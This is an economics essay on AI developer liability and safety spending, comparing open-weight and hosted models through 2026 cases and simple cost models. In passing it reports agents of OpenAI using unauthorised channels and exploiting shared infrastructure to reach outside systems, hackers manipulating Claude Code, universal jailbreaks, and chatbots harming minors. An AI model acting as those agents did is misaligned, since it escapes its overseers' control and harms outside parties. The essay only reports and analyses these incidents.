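Families who sued over chatbots have done better than the victims of the break-ins. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, where people create and talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities or fictional characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company, Google and Google's parent Alphabet after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Her suit alleged that Character Technologies neither alerted her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts to its chatbots. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* (2026) reports that Character Technologies and Google agreed early in 2026 to settle several suits by families in states including Colorado, Florida, Texas and New York. Character Technologies also put new limits on what minors could do on the platform.

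State governments also brought cases. Kentucky's attorney general alleged in January that the chatbots had "preyed on children and led them into self-harm". Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a false licence number (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* describes both cases).

These families had advantages that the dental clinic in the earlier example lacks. The people harmed were the company's own users, and their parents knew which service they had used and could show a court the conversations. Under these conditions, exclusive control does seem to make a developer answerable. The suits don't show that a stranger harmed by a customer's crime would do as well in court.

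On 12 October 2026 Character filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 11, an American procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that, according to court papers, it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month because of spending on computing and staff. That is about $100 million a year, while the company estimated its total debts at between $50 million and $100 million. With losses that large, it might well have failed without any lawsuits.

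Character hopes to use its bankruptcy to resolve all the claims against it together, including the state investigations and private suits. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a bankrupt company has $60 million left for ordinary creditors and owes them $60 million. Victims then establish another $90 million of claims with the same priority. The company now owes $150 million and pays 40 cents on the dollar. The victims receive $36 million, which comes entirely out of the other creditors' share. The additional claims cost the shareholders nothing, because they would have received nothing anyway. This is an example of the judgment-proof problem, and it means that some of the cost of harm falls on creditors such as landlords and suppliers, who had no say in how the company designed its chatbots.

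The families who settled could also pursue Google, which has the money to pay. Google had licensed Character's technology in 2024 and rehired its founders. Karandeep Anand, a later chief executive, left in 2026 to become chief technology officer of Disney, which has agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to Character's intellectual property unless somebody bids more. The founders and Anand had all moved to other jobs before Character filed. Any shares they still held have presumably lost most of their value, but they seem to have borne much less of the cost than the company did.

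### Slower research and subsidised tools

The clean-up bill was probably a small part of what the July break-in cost OpenAI, because delays are expensive for a company racing its rivals to the next model. An OpenAI engineer told a security conference in August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI later said it was developing models more slowly while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefense effort amid AI safety scrutiny*.

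In the one-variable example, a slowdown counts as part of *x*, the amount the developer spends on safety, and not as a share of the harm. It may still indicate how large a share the developer expects to bear, since a developer with a χ near zero would have no reason to slow down to protect strangers.

OpenAI would also have had reasons to fix its agents' behaviour if they had never affected Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure before they reached anyone else's systems. A model that ignores the limits of its task is also hard to sell.

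Another reason was that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini expects its handling of the incident to affect their price. This effect could matter far more than any lawsuit. If investors value a developer at $1 trillion, a 1 per cent fall costs its owners $10 billion, more than a thousand times the likely cost of OpenAI's log search. Investors could therefore punish recklessness severely without any victim going to court, and this may be the best evidence from 2026 for premise 2.

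But investors care about harm only so far as they expect it to reduce the company's profits. They might mark OpenAI's shares down heavily for an incident that frightened its business customers, and hardly at all for misuse that hurt thousands of people who would never find out which model had been involved. The share price reflects losses that investors expect others to impose on the company, so it adds no penalty for harm that nobody else penalizes. Listed companies that publish weights, such as Alibaba, face the same pressure from investors.

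In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access to its security tools, plus training and technical support. The first recipients were to be American water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments, community banks and similar organisations, which may well be safer as a result.

The programme probably costs OpenAI less than $1 billion. Forlini cites a report that the company earns a 70 per cent margin on computing, so a dollar's worth of access costs it about 30 cents to provide. If the whole commitment were free computing, valued at list price, it would cost OpenAI about $300 million. The programme may also win customers. More importantly for χ, nothing suggests that the commitment would shrink if OpenAI ran its next test more carefully. In that respect it resembles the flat fee in the earlier example, which left safety spending unchanged.

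### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed the documents for its initial public offering. They run to 335 pages, and nearly a third of them deal with risk, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company that sells shares in the United States has to warn buyers of what could lose them money. Harm to other people belongs in the filing only if it might also hurt shareholders, so the filing is an unusual source on which harms a developer expects to pay for. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about the risks to everyone else. One would expect little coverage of those risks wherever χ is low.

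In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warns that customers could use its models to develop weapons, commit fraud and attack computer networks, and that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and finances. It admits that people may get round its filters and monitoring, that someone may switch them off by accident, and that its identity checks vary with how a customer reaches the model. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that the filing cites a September 2025 case in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations. They succeeded in a few cases.

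Anthropic's warning to investors that misuse could cost it money doesn't show how likely it thinks such losses are, or how much of the victims' losses it would have to cover. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before going public. A company has good reason to mention anything that could conceivably go wrong, since shareholders may sue over a risk it left out.

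Anthropic says in its filing that people could sue it over harm its models cause, and that it may be unable to insure itself adequately. It warns that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might lack the capacity or expertise to cover losses from a catastrophe.

Insurance can make a developer pay for the risk of a disaster before it happens. If an insurer thinks a company has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, it will charge at least $100 million a year. If better safeguards halve the chance, the premium can fall by $50 million, which gives the company a reason to install them. But the insurer must be able to judge the risk, and AI has little history of claims to go on. The insurer must also be able to pay, which is easier when losses are independent, as house fires in different cities are. A dangerous flaw in a widely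 used model could cause losses for many policyholders on the same day. If no insurer offers enough cover, the developer has to cover the remaining losses itself, and it can pay only up to the value of what it owns.

Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing. It could pay the full cost of the $50 billion disaster that bankrupted the developer in the earlier example in cash, so at least one young closed developer is far from judgment-proof for harms of that size. But its cash would cover only 13 per cent of a disaster costing $1 trillion. Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing. If a disaster cut off its revenue, its suppliers could have large claims on the same money as the victims.

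A developer that expects to pay for harm can try to prevent the harm or to change the law so that it pays less. OpenAI has done some of both. In April 2026, the German technology magazine t3n (2026), citing *Wired*, reported that OpenAI was supporting an American law to limit developers' liability. The magazine described this as a wish for clear rules on who is liable when AI causes a catastrophe, and such clarity would have some value for victims too. But a limit on liability reduces χ for the disasters in which it is already lowest. OpenAI's support for the law also suggests that it takes the threat of liability seriously, because a company certain that it would never have to pay would gain little from a limit.

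Developers may find the cost of falling behind the hardest to accept. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators voluntarily, but it will slow the development of more powerful models only if the rest of the industry does too. In its filing, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't manage to use AI to build better AI. There is a respectable argument for slowing down only if others do. Suppose four developers each contribute equally to the risk of a disaster. If one of them halves its contribution by slowing down, the total risk falls by an eighth, and by less if its customers move to the other three. That developer would bear the whole cost of the delay, while nearly all the people it made safer would never have paid it anything.

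## How publishing weights changes spending on safety

The companies in the 2026 cases had all kept their weights, so they could change or stop their models after something went wrong. A developer that publishes weights has to do nearly all its safety work before release. It may spend more then than a closed developer would, because nobody can undo the release. But it also gives up the safeguards that need continuing control, and its cost share, χ, may fall, giving it less reason to spend on safety.

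### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has an undetected ability to break into hospital networks. If the developer hosts the model, it will notice the attacks after they have done $20 million of harm and withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, the attacks will continue until they have done $500 million of harm. A $1 million test before release would reveal the ability. The test prevents an expected $2 million of harm if the developer hosts the model and $50 million if it publishes the weights.

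A closed developer with a χ of 0.04 would save only $80,000 by testing, so it wouldn't test. An open-weight developer with the same χ would save $2 million, and it would test if it would lose little by holding back a dangerous model. Irreversibility can therefore make a developer more careful even when the developer bears very little of the harm.

But the test is worth paying for only if a bad result would change the developer's decision to publish. With χ at 0.04, the developer's share of $500 million of harm is $20 million. If publishing is worth $30 million to the developer and it has no cheap way to remove the capability, it will publish whatever the test shows, so it has no financial reason to test.

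### Care before and after release

The one-variable example treated safety spending as a single sum. Now let *a* be what the developer spends before release and *b* what it spends afterwards, in millions of dollars. The expected harm from a hosted model, also in millions, is

100/((1 + a)(1 + b))

The developer minimises its spending plus its share of the harm:

a + b + 100χ/((1 + a)(1 + b))

Suppose χ is 0.64. An extra dollar spent before release saves the developer 64/((1 + *a*)²(1 + *b*)) dollars, and an extra dollar spent after release saves 64/((1 + *a*)(1 + *b*)²). The developer stops increasing its spending when both savings have fallen to one dollar. This happens when *a* and *b* are equal and (1 + *a*)³ is 64, so the developer spends $3 million at each stage. The remaining harm is $6.25 million.

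If the developer publishes the weights, *b* is 0. Once it has spent $3 million before release, the next dollar would save it $4 instead of $1, because no later safeguard will catch what the earlier ones miss. It therefore spends $7 million in total. Harm still doubles to $12.5 million, because the extra work before release doesn't fully replace the work the developer can no longer do afterwards. If χ also falls to 0.04, the developer spends only $1 million and harm rises to $50 million.

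The table shows these results in millions of dollars, along with those for a closed developer that has a low cost share.

| Release and cost share | Spending before | Spending after | Expected harm | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, χ = 0.64 | 3 | 3 | 6.25 | 10 |
| Published, χ = 0.64 | 7 | 0 | 12.5 | 15 |
| Hosted, χ = 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 39.7 | 2.8 |
| Published, χ = 0.04 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 3 |

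A developer that bears 64 per cent of the harm either way pays $5 million more if it publishes, so it will want to gain at least that much from publishing. If publishing cuts its share of the harm (χ) to 4 per cent, it pays $7 million less by publishing.

In this example, the developer's cost share affects harm more than control does. The closed developer with a χ of 0.04 could do a lot to reduce harm after release but has little reason to, and its model does more than three times as much harm as the published model of a developer with a χ of 0.64. This result depends on the invented formula, which makes a dollar spent after release exactly as useful as a dollar spent before. Control would matter more if monitoring worked much better than anything a developer can do before release.

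### When modifiers undo the work

So far, the example has assumed that everything the developer does before release lasts. Let *r* be the fraction of that work that survives modification. Expected harm from the published model becomes

100/(1 + ra)

With χ at 0.64, an extra dollar saves the developer 64*r*/(1 + *ra*)² dollars. It stops when this equals one dollar, which gives

a = (8√r − 1)/r

| Fraction that survives, r | Spending before release ($ million) | Expected harm ($ million) |
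|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 12.5 |
| 1/4 | 12 | 25 |
| 1/16 | 16 | 50 |
| 1/64 | 0 | 100 |

When modifiers destroy part of the developer's safety work, more harm remains to be prevented, so at first the developer spends more. But it still pays the full price of a safeguard and keeps only part of the benefit. Spending peaks at $16 million, when a sixteenth of the work survives. When only a sixty-fourth survives, even the first dollar saves the developer no more than a dollar, so it spends nothing. A developer with a χ of 0.04 already spends nothing when a quarter of its work survives.

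A safety budget is therefore a poor measure of how safe a release is. The open-weight developer that spends $16 million leaves eight times as much harm as the closed developer that spends $6 million.

Different safeguards have different values of *r*. Refusal training has little effect left after a deliberate attempt to remove it, while the effect of filtering training data takes longer to undo. A developer that decides to publish should therefore shift spending from refusal training to data filtering, even if its total budget stays the same. Moonshot took a step of this kind when it removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

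The value of *r* also depends on who is trying to misuse the model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. Zhang wants developers to state which attacker they have in mind before they test a model, and thinks this is most urgent for open-weight developers, which have to anticipate every attacker. A refusal may stop a novice who downloads the official copy and doesn't know how to fine-tune it. But once a skilled person has uploaded an altered copy, the novice can download that instead, so a safeguard may last only until someone is able to remove it and willing to share the result.

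### Why companies give their weights away

In the two-stage example, publishing loses money for a developer whose share of the harm stays the same, so such a developer would publish only if it expected to gain something else. Its reasons for publishing also affect which kinds of safety it has an incentive to pay for.

Some companies sell a product that people use with their model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and charges businesses for running them in its cloud. The free model brings customers to the paid service. Those customers can leave if the model keeps making expensive mistakes, so Alibaba may still bear a fairly large share of the cost of accidents even though anyone can download Qwen.

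A company can also publish weights to weaken its rivals. A closed developer can't charge much for work that a free model does almost as well. A company that earns little from its models loses less than its rivals when prices fall, and may gain if it buys AI services itself. For this purpose the free model has to be capable and cheap to run, but it doesn't need safeguards against misuse. Customers who dislike refusals may even prefer a rival's model without safeguards.

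If many people build on a model, it can become a standard. Xu and colleagues cite a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models as of August 2026. Engineers who have learned to adapt one Qwen model will find the next one easier to adapt, as will anyone who uses their tools. People who build products want a reliable base, which gives the developer a reason to prevent accidents. But a model that refuses too much is harder for them to adapt.

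Publishing weights can also improve a company's reputation and help it recruit researchers, and the wish to protect that reputation can encourage safety. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) write in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that where regulation is missing or unsettled, reputational risk is often a key motive for safety measures. Their paper came out of a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University organised, and some of them work for companies that publish weights. But harm is harder to trace to the developer once a model has passed through several hands, so reputation does less to protect third parties.

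#### A model of openness and safety costs

In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) model a developer that chooses how open to make a general-purpose model. A specialist company then adapts it, and the two share the revenue. Making the model more open lowers the price the developer can charge, but improves its reputation and shifts more of the running costs to users. They find that, without regulation, a developer with a strong model tends to keep it closed because it can sell the model without anyone else's improvements. Weaker models are more likely to be partly open. This fits Google's practice of publishing smaller models while keeping its best ones closed.

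Qiu and colleagues then add a regulator that sets a threshold of openness and penalises developers that fall below it. The better a developer's model, the larger the penalty needed to make the developer open it further. A smaller penalty costs the developer money without making the model more open. If the penalty and the threshold are both too high, the developer withdraws the model from the market.

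The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models similarly rewards developers for opening models below the systemic-risk level, whether or not they have made those models safer.

Qiu and colleagues treat safety only as a cost of openness. They include risk management in the cost of releasing a model, which rises with the model's openness and performance. Under this assumption, a developer that opens a strong model has to spend more on safety. In reality, a developer can publish the weights without managing the risks, and is most tempted to do so when χ is low.

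#### How openness can lose a customer

Xu and colleagues explain why a developer might be very open at one time and much less open later. In their model, an incumbent developer sells access to a deployer, which adapts the model for its users. In the first period, the incumbent chooses a high or low licence fee and a level of openness, η (eta), which includes documentation and tools as well as weights. In the second period, an entrant offers another model at the low fee, and the deployer either stays or switches.

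Openness makes the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer uses it more and pays more in fees. But the deployer can reuse some of what the incumbent has published, such as settings and tools, when it adapts the entrant's model. Experience works in the incumbent's favour. The more the deployer has worked with the incumbent's model, the cheaper it becomes to adapt that developer's next one. In the second period both developers are as open as possible and charge the low fee, so the deployer stays if

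kQ₁ ≥ η

where Q₁ is the amount of adaptation it did in the first period and *k* measures how much that experience saves. This gives the incumbent a threshold of openness. If it is any more open than that, it loses the deployer. At a first-period fee of *w*, the threshold is

k(θ − w)/(2c − k(θ − w))

where θ is the deployer's revenue per unit of use and *c* sets the cost of adaptation. A lower fee raises the threshold, because the deployer uses the model more and gains more experience with it.

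The incumbent has three strategies worth considering. Under "Harvest", it opens the model fully, charges the high fee and lets the deployer leave. Under "Defend", it also charges the high fee but limits openness to the threshold so that the deployer stays. Under "Dominate", it charges the low fee, which lets it be more open and still keep the deployer.

In one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations, the maximum openness is 1.5 and the two fees are 2.5 and 0.5. Putting these values into their formulas shows that the incumbent chooses Harvest, with full openness, until *k* reaches 0.19. It then switches to Defend and cuts openness to about 0.32. Openness climbs to 0.42 as *k* rises further, then jumps to 1.14 when *k* reaches about 0.24 and the incumbent switches to Dominate. So a developer that expects to keep its customers may become much less open and then more open, without any change in how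 dangerous its model is.

Xu and colleagues also consider a law requiring full openness. An incumbent that would have chosen Dominate can no longer keep the deployer, so it has no reason to keep its fee low and raises it. The deployer may then do less adaptation, even though the model is easier to adapt. They call the result an "openness trap" if this loss exceeds the later gain from making the entrant's model easier to adapt. The trap can disappear if the deployer can take its experience to another model.

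The model leaves out harm to outsiders and spending on safety, and it assumes that the competing AI models are about equally capable. It therefore can't show whether an open developer takes more or less care, but it does show that a company can have strong commercial reasons, unrelated to danger, for changing its release policy. Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025. In April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark through its own apps and an API, without downloadable weights. Either worry about misuse or a decision that the model was good enough to sell could explain the change.

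### Publishing in a race

Developers also compete to have the best model, and publishing affects their position. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a race in which each team cares only about the distance between itself and its best rival. A team that publishes gains from outside improvements, bug fixes and new recruits, but its rivals can learn from what it publishes. It publishes if it gains more than its best rival does.

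Suppose three teams have reached 100, 95 and 70 points on some scale of progress, and publishing a model adds 4 points to the team that does it. If the leader published, the second team would also gain 6 points. The leader would then be ahead by 104 to 101, and its lead would have shrunk from 5 points to 3, so it keeps its model closed. If the third team publishes, the leader learns little and gains 1 point. The third team's gap to the leader falls from 30 points to 27, so it publishes.

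What other rivals learn affects the leader's decision only if it lets one of them overtake the best rival. If the third team gained 20 points from the leader's model, it would still have only 90, so the leader's decision wouldn't change.

Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that teams that are behind in the race are more likely to publish, which roughly matches what has happened. They measure social benefit by total scientific progress and leave out misuse. If every team gains from what the others publish, progress is greatest when everybody publishes, and the leader slows it by keeping its work secret. But the teams with the most reason to publish may also have the least money for testing, and a team trying to catch up has a reason to release its model quickly.

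It is harder to predict how publishing weights affects the care everyone else takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that some kinds of openness could make the race closer around the time when advanced AI arrives. A developer might then be unable to win if it used any safety method that causes delay or limits performance. For example, a developer with a year's lead can spend three months on tests and still finish first, but it can't do so if published weights reduce its lead to three weeks.

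Openness has the opposite effect in the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). Three labs are moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing to use to make its models more capable. A catastrophe would destroy what all three have at stake, but the lab that arrives first has the best chance of a large commercial prize. In the main scenario, the labs race through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. If a common rule limited their research, the period would last 69 months and the probability would be about 4 per cent. These are not forecasts, since the 18 months and the 75 per cent come from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project.

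The labs race partly because each wants the prize and partly because each ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to the others. If every lab published its findings on capabilities immediately, no lab could get ahead, so moving faster would no longer help a lab win the prize. Each lab's research would also make the other labs' models more capable, and all the resulting danger would threaten that lab's own stake. Gan finds that the labs would then slow down to the pace of the common rule. The share of computing that goes to safety research is fixed in the model, so the labs take more care by slowing down, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate.

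Gan acknowledges that real releases fall well short of this ideal. They come late, labs keep some of their research private, and foreign rivals can read what a lab publishes. Weights also reveal a finished model without fully revealing how to train a better one. A leader whose rivals publish only weights therefore keeps some of its advantage and has a prize to race for, and it may have less time for safety. Bostrom's concern seems more relevant than Gan's result when labs publish only weights.

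### What developers have done

It is hard to isolate the effect of publishing weights on safety spending, because open-weight and closed developers differ in other ways. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, while the best-known closed developers are American and can draw on far more capital than many of their open-weight rivals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites Graham Webster of Stanford, who says Chinese rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. The article also reports that some closed models were reviewed for hacking risks under a voluntary White House framework, which did not yet seem to cover open ones. If a closed American developer does more testing than an open-weight Chinese one, the reason could therefore be its country, its wealth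 or attention from officials, rather than its decision to keep its weights private.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 looks like a case of low spending. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on 16 June 2026. Its hacking abilities were similar to Claude Opus 4.6's, which Anthropic had released in February. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and military uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

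The missing refusals don't prove that Z.ai bears little of the harm. Modifiers can easily remove refusals from published weights, so even a developer that bore most of the harm might see little value in them. CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results of its own on hacking benchmarks, and The Next Web found that it had published no safety framework for the model. These omissions are stronger evidence, because fine-tuning the weights can't remove a test result and a developer that expected to answer for misuse would have had good reason to do this work. Z.ai may, however, have run tests that it did not publish.

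Z.ai was more careful with its next model, GLM-5.3. In August it warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The developer, its country and its way of releasing models were the same as two months earlier, so they can't explain the difference. But the new model was more capable, and GLM-5.2 had attracted attention. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. Two weeks is a short delay, but a developer with no concern about the consequences wouldn't have delayed at all.

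OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss but also sells access to closed models, which allows a comparison within one company. Zhang reports some results of the tests OpenAI ran before publishing the weights. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

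OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights although it accepted that this could add some biological capability to what was already available. It first tested a maliciously trained version, as the two-stage example predicts for a developer that has a substantial cost share and can't correct a mistake later. But OpenAI's hosted business probably explains part of its care, because an attack with gpt-oss could frighten the customers and investors the rest of the company depends on. A developer that only published weights would have less to lose.

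Even thorough tests can show only that a system is dangerous, not that it is safe, as David Krueger, a machine learning researcher whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026. That month, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help state programmes with moderate resources to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could release the model and keep watching how people used it, but an open-weight developer with the same doubt couldn't reverse its decision after publishing the weights.

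Keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee good safeguards either. The Next Web reports that another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals on many subjects) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models were closed, so their developers could still block the prompts after learning about them, but that doesn't show whether they had spent enough on safeguards before release. These cases suggest that practices differ widely both among developers who publish weights and among those who don't, but there are too few cases to show how much of the difference between the two groups comes from publishing.

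### Safety work that the developer does not pay for

Outsiders can also make a published model safer. François and colleagues argue that access to a model's inner workings helps them find problems and develop ways to control its behaviour. Their paper came out of a meeting where more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists mapped the available safety tools and proposed research to fill the gaps. Some safety tools come from companies. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight filter that checks text and images against rules written in ordinary language, and Cisco has released models that look for security flaws in code.

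In the two-stage example, suppose outsiders spend $3 million on safeguards for a published model, and their work is as effective as a closed developer's would have been after release. With χ at 0.64, the open-weight developer spends $3 million before release, instead of the $7 million it would spend without outside help. Expected harm is $6.25 million, the same as for the hosted model. The developer's total cost is $7 million, less than if it had hosted the model and done all the safety work itself. Outside work can therefore replace the safeguards lost through publishing, although it also lets the developer spend less before release.

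Outsiders may also find flaws sooner when weights are published. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) models well-meaning and malicious hackers who choose which computer systems to examine, where only examining a closed system takes resources. In every stable outcome of the model, a well-meaning hacker is more likely to be the first to reach an open system than a closed one. The result concerns computer systems in general. Finding a flaw early in an AI model is less useful if the developer can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

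Companies that deploy open models pay for much of the safety work themselves. François and colleagues note that most closed models used through an API come with some safety features, such as input and output filters. A company that deploys an open model often has to assemble its own. The tools overlap, many don't work together, and the lack of common standards makes them more expensive to use. If a hundred companies each spend $50,000 fitting similar filters, they pay $5 million for work that one developer might have done for much less. François and colleagues also found too few safety tests for languages other than English and for models that handle images or sound, and weak defences against hidden instructions that hijack an agent.

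Nobody is required to fund this work, and those who do it receive only a small part of the benefit, so outsiders will probably do too little of it, for the same reason that developers do too little. The work also helps mainly against accidents and misuse of products whose owners want to prevent misuse, since an extortionist who runs the model at home will leave the filters out.

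## Who bears the harm and who benefits when weights are public

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people have to do work that a closed developer could do for them, but they also get things that a closed developer would charge for. The developer decides whether to publish mainly based on its own gains and losses, while whether the public is better off also depends on everyone else's.

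### Costs that leave the developer

Once the weights are public, the clinic in the ransom example has to rely more on its own backups, security staff and insurance. It pays for these even in years when nobody attacks it.

Sites that store models, such as Hugging Face, do some of the policing. Kapoor and colleagues consider it feasible and right to crack down on image models tailored to make sexual images of people without their consent. They think it is too late to stop general image models from spreading, because many run on an iPhone or a MacBook. A site that cracks down on the tailored versions has to find them among its uploads, judge the doubtful cases and answer complaints. The people it protects pay it nothing, so it has the same reason as a developer to do too little.

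Social networks face similar costs. In September, the UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people). These measures have to catch images from any model, so a network pays to filter images from models it had nothing to do with.

Deployers of open-weight models have to add their own filters, and they may not know what else the developer has left to them. Kapoor and colleagues note that people generally expect a closed model to meet the safety standards of a finished product, but that nobody has settled how the developer and the user of an open-weight model should divide the responsibility. A test may go undone because each assumes the other has run it.

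Taxpayers fund the police and much of the defence of public systems. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that receives and checks reports of software flaws found with AI, then passes them to those who defend government and critical infrastructure. Commey notes that the announcement included no figures for repairs made or harm prevented. Closed models find flaws too, so publishing weights accounts for only part of this cost.

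### Benefits that the developer does not collect

People who run a model on their own computers don't have to send anyone their data, which matters to a hospital with patient records or a lawyer with confidential files. The same privacy protects extortionists. Running a model yourself also lets you keep the same version as long as you like. Closed developers regularly retire models, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that scientists then can't repeat experiments that used them. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that only an AI whose weights you hold can really be your property, and that everyone else uses AI subject to a company's rules.

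Public services value independence from their suppliers. A US memorandum of June 2026 requires government agencies to make sure that no vendor can disable or substantially change a system used for national security on its own. An agency that runs a downloaded model on its own machines largely avoids this risk. Smaller organisations can do the same with smaller models. The larger gpt-oss model needs a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs 16 gigabytes.

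Rival developers and researchers who start from published weights save the cost of training. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 rental prices.

Published models are also often cheaper to use, for attackers as well as businesses. Commey reports AISI's estimates that one long hacking exercise would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. Meta claimed in 2024 that developers could run Llama 3.1 405B themselves for roughly half the cost of using GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. Businesses would also have to pay engineers to keep the model running, which would reduce the saving.

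These prices don't measure what open models are worth to the economy. An estimate of that would need to include how much people use downloaded copies, which no developer can fully observe, and what they would have used instead. It would also need to separate new value from money that merely changes hands. Suppose a closed developer sells 1 million units of a service at $10 each, and each unit costs it $2 to provide. Another company publishes a model that is nearly as good, and the closed developer cuts its price to $6 to keep its customers, who now buy 1.5 million units. The customers gain $4 million on the units they were already buying and $1 million on the extra units, which are worth $8 each to them on average. But the closed developer's profit falls from $8 million to $6 million, so society's net gain is $3 million. The company that published the model may receive none of that gain.

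A private developer may therefore publish too little. For example, a release might cost the developer $10 million in lost subscriptions, do $20 million of harm to strangers, and bring $50 million of benefits to users, defenders and researchers. Even counting the developer's full loss, the net benefit would be $20 million, but the developer would keep the weights private.

A developer may also publish too much. Suppose another release earns the developer $10 million, gives other people $20 million in benefits and does them $50 million of harm. Society loses $20 million, but a developer that bears less than a fifth of the harm will still publish, because its share of the harm is less than the $10 million it earns.

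Making the developer pay for all the harm would prevent that loss, but it could also prevent a good release. If publishing earns the developer $10 million, causes $20 million of harm and brings others $50 million, the net gain is $40 million. But with a cost share (χ) of 1, the developer would lose $10 million, so it wouldn't publish. A high χ leads to the right decision only if the developer also receives something for the benefits to others.

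Commey adds that companies' interests depend on what they sell. A cloud provider can profit from both hosted and downloaded models, and a firm that uses a model may care more than its developer about being able to move it elsewhere. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. According to CBS News, they argued that open models strengthen defenders and help people find and repair flaws. Google and Microsoft rent out computers that run such models, and Nvidia sells the processors. Anthropic, which sells hosted access, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. These companies may all be right about safety, but each also has a commercial reason for its position.

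### Sexual images from published models and from Grok

People have used both published and hosted models to make sexual images of others without their consent, so this harm allows a rough comparison between the two. The person in the picture has often never dealt with the developer, even as a customer.

Kapoor and colleagues wrote in February 2024 that people had used published models to make vast numbers of such images over the previous two years. People had long made them with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with simpler AI techniques. With published models, people could fine-tune a model on pictures of a particular person and share the result with others who had no technical skill. Developers' safeguards did little to prevent this because users could easily get round them. There is no reliable total because nobody can count the images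 people make on their own computers.

The hosted case concerns Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026. On Musk's social network, X, users could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person in it, and Grok would post the result in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images*. In those eleven days, if the estimate is right, Grok produced roughly thirty times the Telegram bot's total.

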